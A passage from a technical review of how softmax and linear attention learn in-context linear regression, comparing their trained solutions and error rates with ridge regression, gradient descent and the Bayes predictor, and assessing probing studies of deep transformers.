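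Their own theorem gives no rate in L, and a useful one would be hard to extract from the proof, because the required length depends on how far the two copies can drift apart by time T, and the bound on that drift grows exponentially with T. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine whether 100 examples are enough or a million are needed.

The Bayes risk here is zero, because the labels are noiseless and the limiting prompt is infinite. So the theorem establishes only consistency, the weakest of the three meanings of "Bayes-optimal". Boursier and Boyer point out that their result extends to noisy labels, but the limiting weights would be the same at every noise level, whereas the shrinkage in ridge regression depends on the noise level.

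### Why the convergence bound is so slow

Of the two bounds in the previous section on the distance between a softmax head and its limit, Xu and Fang's gives a squared error of order 1/L, while Boursier and Boyer's decays as a power of L whose exponent can be tiny. The difference comes from the exponential in the attention weights.

When a query's scores have a large variance v, a few weights dominate the sums, and only about L·exp(−v) examples effectively contribute. The squared error therefore scales roughly as exp(v)/L. Xu and Fang consider only queries with v ≤ 1, for which all moments of the weights stay below fixed constants. The numerator and denominator of the softmax average then converge at the ordinary rate, and so does their ratio, because the expected denominator is at least 1. For a single fixed query, Boursier and Boyer get almost the same rate, ln L/L, with a constant that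 grows exponentially with the size of the query.

To bound a training loss, Boursier and Boyer must average over all queries. The average of exp(v) can be infinite, because the score variance v grows with the square of the query's length and Gaussian queries are occasionally very long. They therefore split the queries at a length proportional to √(ln L). The shorter queries contribute at most about ln L/L^(1/3). For the longer ones, they use the fact that a weighted average of tokens can never be longer than the longest token, so the error stays moderate even when the weights are extreme. These longer queries also become rarer as L grows.

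Their bound on this probability is very loose. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls as L^(−1/192) for tokens of unit scale and a key-query matrix of norm 1, so halving it would take a prompt 2¹⁹² times as long. The bound is enough to prove convergence but useless for estimating the error.

Goel and colleagues call the gradient bound "a much weaker L₂ result" than theirs, since it controls little more than the variance of the deviation. They keep the norm of the key-query matrix bounded throughout training, which lets them show that large deviations have exponentially small probability. Their setting is easier in one respect, though, because all their data come from a single linear rule. The weights can learn that rule, so no in-context learning takes place.

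The slow convergence in the proofs also appears, at least partly, in a trained model. Bohbot and colleagues tested BigBird-RoBERTa on document classification. For each query, they replaced full attention with attention to a random sample of tokens, and measured how quickly the results approached those of the full model as the sample grew. Four measures of error shrank in proportion to n^(−α), where n is the sample size and α was between 0.27 and 0.46. Ordinary averaging would give α = 0.5. Documents with a wider range of attention scores converged more slowly.

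### Linear attention, softmax and ridge at equal prompt lengths

To measure the error at realistic prompt lengths, Boursier and Boyer trained single-layer models on prompts with d = 5, Σ = I, label noise of variance 0.1, and task vectors with coordinate variance 1/5. The model is defined with one attention head, either softmax or linear, and separate query, key, value and output matrices. Each run took 500,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent on batches of 128 fresh prompts. They compared the trained models with ridge regression using the correct penalty.

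Linear attention had lower risk than softmax attention at every prompt length L that Boursier and Boyer tried. The gap narrowed as L grew, and both risks approached the noise level of 0.1. This supports their theorem, as they say, but total risk includes label noise, which no predictor can remove, so the models look more alike than they are.

The setting is simple enough to work out the rest of the error directly. For linear attention with the best weights it is exactly

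(d + 1 + dσ²)/(L + d + 1 + dσ²),

which is 6.5/(L + 6.5) here. For ridge regression it approaches dσ²/L = 0.5/L in long prompts. For the softmax head, suppose the key-query block is √b times the identity, so that b sets the size of the scores, and the label factor is 1/√b. Averaging over tasks and queries then gives an error whose leading term is C(b)/L, with

C(b) = (1 − 2b)^(−d/2) · [(1 + σ²)/b + 1/(1 − 2b)],

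as long as b is below ½. The best choice is b ≈ 0.125, where C is about 21.

| Predictor | Error in long prompts, beyond the label noise | At L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression (Bayes) | 0.5/L | 0.0005 |
| One linear attention head | 6.5/L | 0.0065 |
| One softmax head | about 21/L | about 0.02 |

At L = 1,000 the total risks are therefore about 0.10 for ridge regression, 0.11 for linear attention and 0.12 for the softmax head, which would look similar on a plot. But no matter how long the prompt gets, linear attention still has about 13 times the excess error of ridge regression, and the softmax head has about 40 times. In short prompts, the absolute difference is also obvious. With 10 examples, the best linear head has an error of 0.39, compared with 0.125 for least squares and even less for ridge regression.

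When the scores are small, C(b) is close to 6.5 + (1 + σ²)/b. The 6.5 is the error of linear attention, and the other term comes from the plain average of the labels, which a softmax head always includes because its weights are positive and sum to one. This average is zero in expectation but fluctuates from prompt to prompt, and a head with small scores amplifies the fluctuations because it has to scale up its output to compensate for the small scores. Larger scores reduce this problem but concentrate the weight on fewer examples, so a single head has to balance the two effects. The next section explains how two heads can cancel the average between them.

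The same formula shows that C is a problem at the theory's limiting weights. For Σ = I, these weights have b = 1/√d, or 0.447 when d = 5, which makes C about 3,300, mostly because of rare, long queries. With an infinite prompt, the loss is the same for every b, so the initialisation alone determines where training ends up. With a finite prompt, a layer that keeps training can lower its loss by moving towards smaller scores. This does not contradict the theorem, which bounds the final risk. Boursier and Boyer say they have not shown that the weights converge at a fixed prompt length.

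At finite L, the trained linear layer shrinks its coefficients, which resembles Bayesian ridge regression but happens mostly for a different reason. With Σ = I, the layer multiplies the average of yᵢxᵢ by L/(L + 6.5). Only 0.5 of the 6.5 comes from the label noise. The other 6 compensates for random variation in XᵀX. Ridge regression corrects for that variation by computing the inverse for each prompt, while the layer applies the same average correction to every prompt. Without noise, the layer's error would still be 6/(L + 6), although least squares recovers the rule exactly from five examples.

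Boursier and Boyer repeated the experiment with correlated inputs, where the covariance between coordinates i and j was 0.5^|i−j|. Both models again approached the Bayes predictor, but more slowly and with more erratic training. Harder optimisation is a more likely explanation than a loss of attainable accuracy. For the linear head, the total input variance is the same as before, and the formula for A implies that the best achievable error is slightly lower.

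Boursier and Boyer found that training was more stable with softmax attention than with linear attention, where some runs failed and needed a new random seed.

### Where softmax does have an advantage

In a regression prompt with Gaussian inputs, every example carries information about the same rule. A head gains nothing by singling out a few of them, so the selectivity of softmax is mostly a nuisance. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, study a task in which selection is essential. In single-location regression, a prompt contains L tokens without labels, and the target depends on only one of them:

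y = v*·xⱼ,

up to scaling and noise. The position j changes from prompt to prompt. A second direction, k*, helps to identify the relevant token. In one version of the task, that token is shifted along k*. In the other, tokens further along k* are more likely to be the relevant one, and when the signal is very strong the furthest token always is.

In this task, the probability that token i is the relevant one, given the tokens, is proportional to exp(c k*·xᵢ), where c depends on the signal strength. The Bayes predictor averages the values v*·xᵢ, weighted by these probabilities. A softmax head with key direction ck* and value direction v* computes exactly this average, so the best softmax head attains the Bayes risk at every prompt length.

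Linear attention does much worse. In the second version with a very strong signal, softmax has no error at all, and Duranthon and colleagues derive a minimum error for linear attention of

1 − (1 + f²)/L,

where f is the expected maximum of L standard Gaussian variables. This comes to 0.34 for 2 tokens, 0.66 for 10 and 0.93 for 100, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. A linear head gives the largest token only slightly more weight than its neighbours, and in a long prompt the irrelevant tokens drown it out.

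Part of the advantage comes from normalisation alone. Suppose the tokens give no information about the position, and prompts have one, two or three tokens with equal probability. The best prediction is then the unweighted average of the values. Softmax weights sum to one at any length, so a softmax head can compute this average, with an error of 0.39. Linear attention must use one fixed scale for all three lengths and has an error of 0.5.

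Duranthon and colleagues compute the minimum for linear attention only over weights whose key and value directions do not mix. In high dimensions, randomly initialised weights start close to this set. Training keeps them there in the simulations, but the team has no proof that it always does, and other local minima exist outside the set.

When the number of training prompts is limited and grows in proportion to the token dimension, the head must estimate k* and v* from the data, and softmax no longer matches the best possible estimator. It still has a lower error than linear attention in every setting tested. The prediction relies on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but it agrees closely with simulations.

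This fits results from language models. Duranthon and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues (2024), who compared models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Models using alternatives to softmax attention did about as well as softmax models on general language benchmarks but consistently worse at retrieving facts from long texts.

The result is only indirect evidence about in-context regression. The directions k* and v* are the same in every prompt, so the weights can store the linear rule, and the head uses the prompt only to find where to apply it. In the regression task of the earlier sections, the rule changes with each prompt.

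Gabet and colleagues study a task that requires more information from the prompt. The tokens come from several Gaussian clusters, and the task is to remove noise from a query token. The best denoiser identifies the query's cluster and moves the query towards that cluster's centre. In the infinite-prompt limit, two softmax heads can implement this denoiser exactly, while linear attention's error stays well above the optimum with any number of heads. With a residual connection, one set of softmax weights works for all cluster positions and proportions, because the layer gets these from the prompt.

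## What one layer with two or more softmax heads learns

A single softmax head always mixes the plain average of the labels into its prediction. This average carries almost no information about the query's label, and a second head can subtract it. He et al. trained layers with one to four heads and found that every layer with at least two heads learned to do this. The resulting prediction is very nearly one step of gradient descent, which linear attention also learns. A second head therefore closes most of the gap between softmax and linear attention, but the larger gap to ridge regression remains.

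### The trained weights

The main experiments used the same regression task as Boursier and Boyer's, with five independent inputs and label noise of variance 0.1, and every prompt had 40 examples. He et al. started from PyTorch's default random weights and trained all the weight matrices with Adam, a standard variant of stochastic gradient descent, for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 prompts.

After training, two numbers describe each head. The input block of the key-query matrix is ω times the identity, so the score of example i is ω(xᵢ·x_q), and the labels do not affect the scores. The output-value matrix reads only the label and multiplies it by μ. The whole layer therefore computes

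ŷ = ∑ₕ μₕ · [∑ᵢ yᵢ exp(ωₕ xᵢ·x_q) / ∑ᵢ exp(ωₕ xᵢ·x_q)],

where h runs over the heads. Within each head, ω and μ have the same sign.

| Layer | ω | μ | Sum of the products μω |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 | 0.74 |
| Two heads | 0.127 and −0.127 | 3.50 and −3.50 | 0.89 |

The last column is the fraction of each true coefficient that the layer would recover from an infinitely long prompt, since each head would then return μω(w·x_q).

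Layers with three or four heads learn the same predictor as the layer with two. In one four-head run, one head was positive, two were negative, and the weights of the fourth shrank to nearly zero. The μ values again summed to about 3.5 over the positive heads and about −3.5 over the negative heads.

### One head is a kernel smoother

A kernel smoother predicts the label of a new input by averaging the labels of known examples, with more weight on those similar to the new input. It does not assume a linear rule. A softmax head with the weights above is a kernel smoother that measures similarity by exp(ω xᵢ·x_q). If all inputs have the same length, the head is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator with a Gaussian kernel, because the squared distance between xᵢ and x_q then depends only on their inner product. With Gaussian inputs the match is looser, because an example at 3x_q gets more weight than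 one at x_q itself.

Why does training choose a score scale of about 0.5? Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, had already analysed this case. In their approximation, as He and colleagues use it, the error beyond the label noise is

(1 − μω)² + (1 + σ²) μ² exp(dω²)/L.

The first term is the cost of recovering too little or too much of the coefficients. The other is the variance of the weighted average of labels, which grows when the weight falls on fewer examples. If the product μω is fixed, this variance is proportional to exp(dω²)/ω², which is smallest at ω = 1/√d. Minimising over μ as well gives

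μ = √d / (1 + e(1 + σ²)d/L).

For d = 5 and L = 40, the formulas give ω = 0.447 and μ = 1.63, while the learned values are 0.52 and 1.42. Each formula value differs from the learned one by about 15%, but the product ωμ is nearly the same, at 0.73 from the formulas and 0.74 from the learned values.

The leading term of the error falls as 1/L with one head or two, and only the constant differs, as Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024) showed in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*. He and colleagues later wrote that a second head significantly improves the "statistical rate" because it replaces a nonparametric predictor with a parametric one, but in statistics that phrase normally refers to how fast the error falls as examples accumulate. An ordinary kernel smoother has to narrow its kernel as data accumulates, because averaging over a wide region biases the prediction.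 With Gaussian inputs this bias is a constant factor that μ can correct, so a single head can keep a wide kernel and still converge.

Cui and colleagues derived, in different notation, the constant C(b) from the previous section, which was about 21 for a single head. They proved that two heads can do better, and they explain that the layer can then give some examples negative weight. A single head can only give a small positive weight to an example that points away from the query, but under a linear rule such an example is informative once the sign of its label is flipped.

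The two-head layer in the paper's theorem differs from the one learned in training. Its output factors are in the ratio 2 to −1, so the label average does not fully cancel. For d = 5 and no noise, minimising the paper's formulas gives an error of about 19/L for one head and 8/L for this pair of heads. Two exactly opposite heads would reach 6/L, the same as linear attention.

### How opposite heads produce a gradient step

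Let A(γ) be the weighted average of the labels that a head computes with ω = γ. For small γ, exp(γs) is close to 1 + γs. Write sᵢ for xᵢ·x_q, and s̄, ȳ and x̄ for averages over the prompt. Dividing the numerator and denominator by L gives

A(γ) ≈ [ȳ + (γ/L) ∑ᵢ yᵢsᵢ] / (1 + γs̄) ≈ ȳ + (γ/L) ∑ᵢ yᵢ(sᵢ − s̄).

The next term in the expansion is

(γ²/2L) ∑ᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)(sᵢ − s̄)².

The opposite head computes A(−γ). Changing the sign of γ leaves ȳ and the γ² term as they were, along with every other even term, so these all cancel when the layer subtracts one head from the other. The odd terms double. If the output factors are μ and −μ, the prediction is

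ŷ ≈ (2μγ/L) ∑ᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·x_q,

with an error of order μγ³. This is one gradient descent step of size 2μγ on inputs from which the layer has subtracted their mean. He and colleagues call it debiased gradient descent.

The worked example from the first section, with examples (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8) and the query 1, shows the effect of centring. With γ = 0.1 and μ = 5, which give a step of size 1, the positive head's average is 1.5150 and the negative head's is 1.4850. Multiplying the difference by 5 gives a prediction of 0.15, compared with 2.4 from the ordinary gradient step and 0.873 from the Bayes predictor. Centring removes most of the signal because both inputs are positive and only the difference between them is left.

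In typical prompts the inputs average out to nearly zero, so centring reduces accuracy only slightly. For Gaussian inputs, a centred step with L examples is exactly as accurate as an ordinary step with L − 1, if each uses its best step size. At L = 40, the lowest possible errors, beyond the label noise, are 0.143 with centring and 0.140 without. With centring, adding a constant to all the labels does not change the prediction, so the layer would ignore an intercept in the rule.

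The predicted step size for the trained layer is

η = 1/(1 + (1 + σ²)d/L) = 1/(1 + 1.1 × 5/40) = 0.879.

The learned value is 2 × 0.1267 × 3.5006 = 0.887. He and colleagues derive the formula from an approximation for long prompts, but it also gives the exact optimum for a centred step at any prompt length. The optimum without centring would be 0.860, which is further from the learned value. The difference of 0.008 between the learned value and the centred optimum raises the error by less than 0.0001, so training puts little pressure on the layer to remove it.

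### Why training arrives at this solution

With several heads, the approximate error becomes

(1 − ∑ₕ μₕωₕ)² + ((1 + σ²)/L) · [(∑ₕ μₕ)² + d(∑ₕ μₕωₕ)² + (d²/2)(∑ₕ μₕωₕ²)² + …],

where the terms in the square brackets come from expanding the exponential. All of them are squares, so none can offset another. The term (∑μₕ)² is the contribution of the plain label average, and it disappears when the output factors sum to zero. The term d(∑μₕωₕ)² is the unavoidable variance of a gradient step. Opposite heads with equal score scales eliminate the other even terms, and the higher odd terms shrink as ω does. A layer with one head can't make the even terms vanish without predicting zero.

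This explains the order of events during training. At first all weights are small, and the gradient pushes each μ in the direction of its ω and each ω in the direction of its μ, so their signs come to agree. The sum of the output factors also moves towards zero. Once the layer's step is about the right size, the higher terms dominate the remaining gradient. They favour heads whose scales are equal in magnitude, and then smaller scales with larger output factors, so the score scale rises early in training and falls later. In a simulation of gradient flow on the approximate loss, starting from weights of 0.001, the score scale peaked at about 0.57.

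According to the formula, ω should be as close to zero as possible, with μ growing without bound to keep their product fixed. In the trained layer, ω stops at 0.127 because going all the way to zero would lower the approximate loss by only about 0.0001. He et al. note that the stopping point depends on the learning rate, batch size and number of steps.

Using more than two heads doesn't help, for the same reason. Every term beyond the linear one is error in this approximation, and two heads already cancel those that can be cancelled, so a layer with 20 heads would have the same optimum.

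He and colleagues prove that an opposite pair of heads can come as close as desired to a centred gradient step if γ is small enough. They also prove that weights of this kind minimise the approximate loss among layers whose heads all have the same score magnitude and include both signs. They do not prove this for the true loss, and their account of the last stage of training is heuristic.

The bound by He and colleagues on the gap between the two losses is of order dH²/L^(1/5) for H heads. At their settings, with L = 40 and two heads, this expression is about 10 before any constant, while the loss is about 0.24, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. Their experiments provide stronger evidence. The two losses agreed closely over a range of weights when ω and μ were not too large, and full training from random weights repeatedly reached the predicted solution.

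### How close this is to the Bayes predictor

He and colleagues compare the risk of the best centred gradient step with the Bayes risk in a limit where d and L both go to infinity and their ratio d/L approaches a constant ξ. The noise variance must be positive and σ² + 1/ξ must exceed 1, which is always true if there are at least as many examples as dimensions. Then

(risk of the gradient step)/(Bayes risk) ≤ 1 + 1/[σ²(1 + ξσ²)(1 + σ² + 1/ξ)].

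For ξ = 5/40 and σ² = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2.09, close to the true ratio in the limit, 1.94. The bound does not strictly apply to a model with five inputs, and at d = 5 and L = 40 the actual ratio is 2.12, slightly above the bound.

The gradient step has a total risk of 0.243, about twice the 0.114 of ridge regression with the correct penalty. Both risks include the label noise of 0.1. Without the noise they become 0.143 and 0.014, so the layer's avoidable error is about ten times the unavoidable uncertainty about the task vector. Consistent with this, the measured error curves of the trained multi-head layers track those of gradient descent, with and without centring, and are worse than those of tuned ridge regression. He and colleagues describe the gap from ridge regression only as a constant factor.

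The constant also depends heavily on the setting. These values follow from the limiting formulas in their proof:

| d/L | Noise variance | Bound | Ratio of total risks | Ratio without the label noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.1 | 2.09 | 1.94 | 8.6 |
| 1/100 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 10.8 |
| 1/8 | 0.01 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 79 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.6 |

With longer prompts, the bound approaches 1 only because the label noise comes to dominate both risks. If the noise is subtracted from both, their ratio gets slightly worse as prompts grow and tends to (1 + σ²)/σ², or 11 in this case. As the noise goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity. The actual ratio does too, since the Bayes risk goes to zero and the risk of the gradient step does not. The layer is close to Bayes-optimal in a meaningful sense only when the labels are very noisy, because noise then causes most of the error for both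 methods.

Being within a constant factor of the Bayes risk means little unless the factor is small. Always predicting zero has a total risk of 1.1, and no predictor can have less than 0.1, so even ignoring the prompt is optimal up to a factor of 11. In their plain-language summary, He and colleagues write that the transformer predicts "almost as well as the best possible (Bayesian) estimator", which is too strong for the settings they trained on. Deeper transformers, covered in the next section, come much closer to ridge regression.

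Cui and colleagues give another reason for doubt by studying task vectors with a nonzero mean w₀ that is the same in every prompt. A Bayes predictor would start from w₀ and use the examples only to correct it. In long prompts, the best single head does not use w₀ to leading order and still predicts by comparing the query with the examples. Its error is proportional to |w₀|² plus the variance of the task vectors around w₀, so a larger mean makes its predictions worse. The same formula holds for their two-head layer when it reads only the labels. The single head can benefit from storing w₀ in its weights only when the variance of the task vectors is as small as order 1/L.

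### Longer and shorter prompts

He and colleagues tested the layers trained on 40-example prompts using prompts of 10 to 100 examples. The error of the softmax layers, with one head or several, kept falling as the prompts grew, while the error of linear attention began to rise beyond 40 examples.

Linear attention fails on longer prompts because it lacks normalisation. If its weights include the factor 1/40, a prompt of 100 examples makes the step 2.5 times as large. With the best weights for 40 examples, the error at 100 would be about 1.6, which is worse than always predicting zero. Softmax divides by a sum over all the examples in the prompt, so its step size does not depend on the prompt's length. Linear attention would have the same advantage if it divided by the current number of examples.

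However, a constant step size is not what the Bayes predictor requires. The best centred step at length L is L/(L + 5.5) in this task, which is 0.65 for 10 examples and 0.95 for 100. The trained layer uses 0.887 for both. Treating it as an exact centred step gives the following errors, without the label noise:

| Examples in the prompt | Trained step, 0.887 | Best step for that length | Least squares |
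|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.125 |
| 40 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.065 | 0.062 | 0.005 |
| Infinitely many | 0.013 | 0 | 0 |

Within the tested range, the fixed step adds little error on the longest prompts and more on the shortest. On prompts longer than those tested, the error levels off at 0.013 because the layer always shrinks the coefficients by 11%. The single-head layer's error levels off at about 0.07. These layers generalise to longer prompts in the sense that more examples help, but the trained weights are not a consistent estimator. Ridge regression, by contrast, can use the same penalty at every length.

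### Does the exponential matter?

The Taylor argument uses only the first-order behaviour of the exponential, so other functions should work too. He and colleagues tested this by training two-head layers with attention weights proportional to f(score), where f(x) was 1 + Cx, (1 + Cx)² or 1 + tanh(x), with C equal to 0.5, 0.8 or 1. All the layers learned an opposite pair of heads and had errors close to those of gradient descent, apart from small deviations in short prompts for the squared function. They all generalised to longer prompts, which supports the view that normalisation is responsible for this generalisation.

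The step size calculated from the first-order coefficients is 0.88 to 0.89 for the exponential and linear functions, as predicted, but 1.00 to 1.01 for the squared function and 1 + tanh(x). He et al. treat all of these as close to one, but a true step of 1.01 would be about 15% too large. Most of the difference is probably an artefact of the calculation. With the squared function, the average of f over the examples is about 1.10 instead of 1, and dividing by it lowers the step to 0.92. The function 1 + tanh(x) flattens out at larger scores, which also lowers its step to about 0.92.

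### Correlated inputs

He and colleagues also trained a two-head layer on inputs whose coordinates i and j have covariance 0.5^|i−j|. The heads were again opposite and read only the labels, but the input blocks of their key-query matrices became γΩ and −γΩ, where Ω is no longer the identity. The same expansion as before shows that the prediction is a centred gradient step preconditioned by Ω.

The two natural candidates for Ω are Σ⁻¹, the ideal preconditioner for an infinitely long prompt, and the matrix A from the previous section, the best preconditioner for a gradient step at finite L. Here dσ² replaces σ² in A because the task vectors have covariance I/d.

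The covariance matrix in this experiment makes it possible to distinguish Σ⁻¹ from the finite-length matrix. The entries of Σ⁻¹ are exactly zero except on the diagonal and immediately next to it, while the finite-length matrix also has small entries further out. The learned Ω has small entries two places from the diagonal, and overall it is closer to the finite-length matrix. He et al. conjecture that Ω equals the finite-length matrix but have not proved it.

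At L = 40, a step with this preconditioner recovers on average about 93% of the coefficient along a direction where the inputs have variance 2.5, and 73% where they have variance 0.4. Ridge regression also shrinks coefficients more along low-variance directions, but the effect is much weaker, and it would recover about 97% at a variance of 0.4. As with linear attention, most of the layer's shrinkage compensates for random variation in the prompt's inputs.

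### Labels with several components

Chen and colleagues proved the first convergence result for softmax attention with several heads, but in their task the heads serve a different purpose. Each label is a vector whose components follow separate linear rules, and each rule uses its own set of inputs. They proved that, from suitable initial weights, gradient flow assigns each component to the head whose initial weights for it are strongest. They also showed that this head remains the strongest for that component throughout training and converges to the same solution as a single head trained on that component alone.

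Under certain symmetry conditions, the final loss is within a constant factor of the best that a softmax layer with the same number of heads can achieve. This bound is relative to layers of the same design, not to the Bayes predictor. The loss of a one-head layer is provably at least of order H times that of the trained layer with H heads. The H-head layer does better because it divides the components among its heads. Each head is still a kernel smoother and cannot cancel its label average without a partner of the opposite sign.

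He et al. also studied layers in which the number of heads differs from the number of label components. They used six inputs and two label components, each depending on four of the inputs and sharing two. With four heads, the layer formed two pairs of opposite heads, one for each component, and each pair learned to ignore the two inputs irrelevant to its component. In this respect the layer does use prior knowledge, because the relevant inputs were the same in every prompt and training stored which ones they were in the weights.

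With two heads, the layer used a single opposite pair for both components and gave slightly larger score weights to the shared inputs. Three heads are too few for two separate pairs, but the layer still approximated both gradient steps. In the run that He and colleagues describe, one head was negative for one component and positive for the other, and the two remaining heads contributed to both. The roles of the three heads varied from run to run.

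## Deep transformers compared with least squares and ridge regression

A single layer of softmax attention predicts much less accurately than ridge regression, however many heads it has. Transformers with a dozen or more layers come much closer. On prompts like those in training, their predictions nearly match those of least squares when the labels are noiseless, and those of ridge regression with the correct penalty when the labels are noisy. This is good evidence that a trained transformer can be nearly Bayes-optimal after only a few examples. It is weak evidence about how the transformer makes its predictions, and even weaker evidence about the role of attention, because other components of these models can do part of the computation.

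### Noiseless labels

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture. It had 12 layers, 8 heads per layer, a 256-dimensional hidden state and 9.5 million parameters. The inputs had 20 coordinates, the inputs and task vectors were standard Gaussian, and the labels had no noise. Each input and each label was a separate token, so the model first had to match labels to inputs. This step is unnecessary in most of the theory, where one token contains both. The model predicted a label after every example, so it trained on all prompt lengths up to 40. It saw 32 million prompts during training.

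Least squares is the Bayes predictor here because there is no noise. With fewer than 20 examples, it recovers only the projection of the task vector onto the span of the inputs. If error is scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1, the expected error of least squares with L examples is 1 − L/20 until it reaches zero at 20 examples.

The transformer's error stayed close to this line. It was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. At 40 examples, the averaging estimator's error is 0.525, and the best single layer of linear attention would have an error of 0.34. A nearest-neighbour rule also did far worse than the transformer.

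Garg and colleagues held the examples fixed and measured how the prediction changed with the query. For a linear rule, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query is the coefficient vector. The transformer's gradient pointed almost exactly along the projected task vector at every prompt length, so the transformer resolved the ambiguity in short prompts the way the Bayes predictor does. Recalling a training task can't explain its accuracy, because even the best match among its 32 million training vectors would give an error of about 0.2.

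The closeness of the match depended on model size, dimension and training. With twice as many examples as dimensions, the error fell as the models grew from 0.2 to 9.5 million parameters and rose as the dimension went from 10 to 50. Garg and colleagues also used a curriculum, which began with five active coordinates and 11 examples per prompt and gradually added more of both. In 50 dimensions without the curriculum, the loss barely changed in 500,000 steps, so weights that solve the task may be hard to find by training even if they exist.

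### Noisy labels

A noiseless task can't show whether a model shrinks its coefficients correctly. Akyürek and colleagues tested shrinkage with eight-dimensional inputs and a transformer with 16 layers, 4 heads and a hidden size of 512, all chosen by search.

They used two measures of agreement. The squared prediction difference is the average squared difference between two predictors' outputs on the same prompts. For the implicit linear weight difference, they fitted a linear rule to the transformer's predictions for many queries after the same examples, then compared its coefficients with those of a standard estimator. Without noise, both measures, divided by d, were below 0.01 between the transformer and least squares for almost any number of examples. One gradient step, one pass of stochastic gradient descent and nearest neighbours all matched the transformer much less closely.

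They then added label noise and varied both its variance σ² and the prior variance τ². For every combination they tried, the ridge penalty that best described the transformer's predictions was the Bayes-optimal value, σ²/τ². These results are averages over prompts with fewer than eight examples. Neither Xu and Fang's construction nor the long-prompt theorem for a trained layer gives this result, because the limiting weights in both don't depend on the noise level.

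The match is not exact, because ridge regression's predictions are always linear in the query, while the transformer's were not quite linear when the prompt had fewer than eight examples. A linear fit to the transformer's predictions improved as examples were added, and Akyürek and colleagues conclude that the model's "hypothesis class is not purely linear".

### When predictions can tell estimators apart

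This agreement shows that training succeeded, but it adds no separate evidence that the model runs a ridge algorithm. As the first section showed, a predictor's excess error is its average squared distance from the Bayes prediction. Here, that is exactly the squared prediction difference between the transformer and the correct ridge regression, so any model that reaches nearly the lowest possible loss must agree with ridge regression, whatever it computes internally.

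Agreement with one estimator is also uninformative where several estimators coincide. Suppose d = 20 and both the noise and each coordinate of the task vector have variance 1. Standard formulas for Gaussian inputs then give the following errors per dimension, leaving out the label noise:

| Examples | Least squares | Ridge, correct penalty | Squared difference between their predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
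| 10 | 0.556 | 0.545 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.0127 | 0.0125 | 0.0002 |

With 100 examples, least squares and ridge regression make nearly identical predictions. They differ most when the number of examples L is close to the dimension d, because XᵀX is then nearly singular and least squares amplifies the noise. At 20 or 21 examples, the expected error of least squares is infinite. Garg and colleagues' model, which was trained without noise, has an error peak in the same place when noise is added at test time, so it learned least squares rather than a regularized version. An experiment that averages over long prompts or uses very little noise can show a close match to ridge regression without testing whether the model applies the ridge penalty.

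Akyürek and colleagues chose a better range, but a difference below 0.01 still doesn't identify a single estimator. With d = 8 and four noiseless examples, ridge regression with a penalty of 0.1 differs from least squares by less than 0.003. Only the ranking of the candidates distinguishes the two, and it depends on which candidates are included.

### Smaller models

Akyürek and colleagues varied the number of layers, without label noise, and found what they call algorithmic phases. Of the predictors compared, one-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though still not close to it. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and models with eight or more layers were closest to least squares.

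Hidden size had a similar effect. A transformer needed at least 16 hidden units to predict like ridge regression in eight dimensions, and at least 32 in 16 dimensions. Both are below d², where d is the number of dimensions. The hidden size in the paper's construction grows as d², so the trained transformers apparently used a method that needs fewer hidden units.

The ridge phase is not Bayesian caution. Without noise the correct penalty is zero, so these models shrink their coefficients when they shouldn't, and Akyürek and colleagues say that such models do not make minimum-risk predictions. It is also doubtful that they use ridge regression. The reference predictors include one batch gradient step but not several, and a few steps can easily pass for ridge. Take three directions along which the sum of squared inputs is 2, 8 and 16, and a learning rate of 1/16. The fraction of the true coefficient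 that each method recovers is:

| Sum of squares | Three gradient steps | One gradient step | Ridge, penalty 2 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1 |

A model that took exactly three gradient steps would be classified as ridge regression in a comparison with the other three columns, because its summed squared distance is 0.05 from ridge, 0.18 from one step and 0.46 from least squares. The three phases could therefore be one iterative method at different stages, with more layers allowing more steps. Predictions alone can't rule this out.

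Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, note that training a linear model by gradient descent with Gaussian noise added to the inputs can give the ridge solution without an explicit penalty, which is another example of different procedures leading to the same predictor. Akyürek and colleagues recognize the difference between predictor and procedure, and treat their comparisons as describing what the model computes but not how. In their conclusion, they nevertheless write that transformers "empirically implement this range of algorithms", which is a stronger claim than the comparisons support.

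### Probing the hidden states

Akyürek and colleagues froze a transformer trained on four-dimensional inputs and trained probes to recover two quantities from its hidden states, the vector Xᵀy and the least-squares weight vector, each computed from the examples so far. The probes could recover Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the weight vector from around layer 12. One would expect this order if the model first summarised the data and then solved for the coefficients. Small neural networks recovered both quantities better than linear maps did, so the hidden states encode them nonlinearly, unlike in the theoretical constructions.

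Two checks count against the possibility that the probes were powerful enough to do the regression themselves. The probes failed on the input layer, where all the raw examples are present. They also did much worse on a control transformer that never needed to infer the task vector, because it was trained with the same one in every prompt. The main model's hidden states therefore hold this information in a more accessible form because the task requires it.

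But the probes can't identify the algorithm, because gradient descent also computes Xᵀy and ends near the same weight vector. Akyürek and colleagues refer to "moment matrices", but they probed only the vector Xᵀy. Probing XᵀX or its inverse would provide more information about how the model corrects for correlations in the prompt's inputs.

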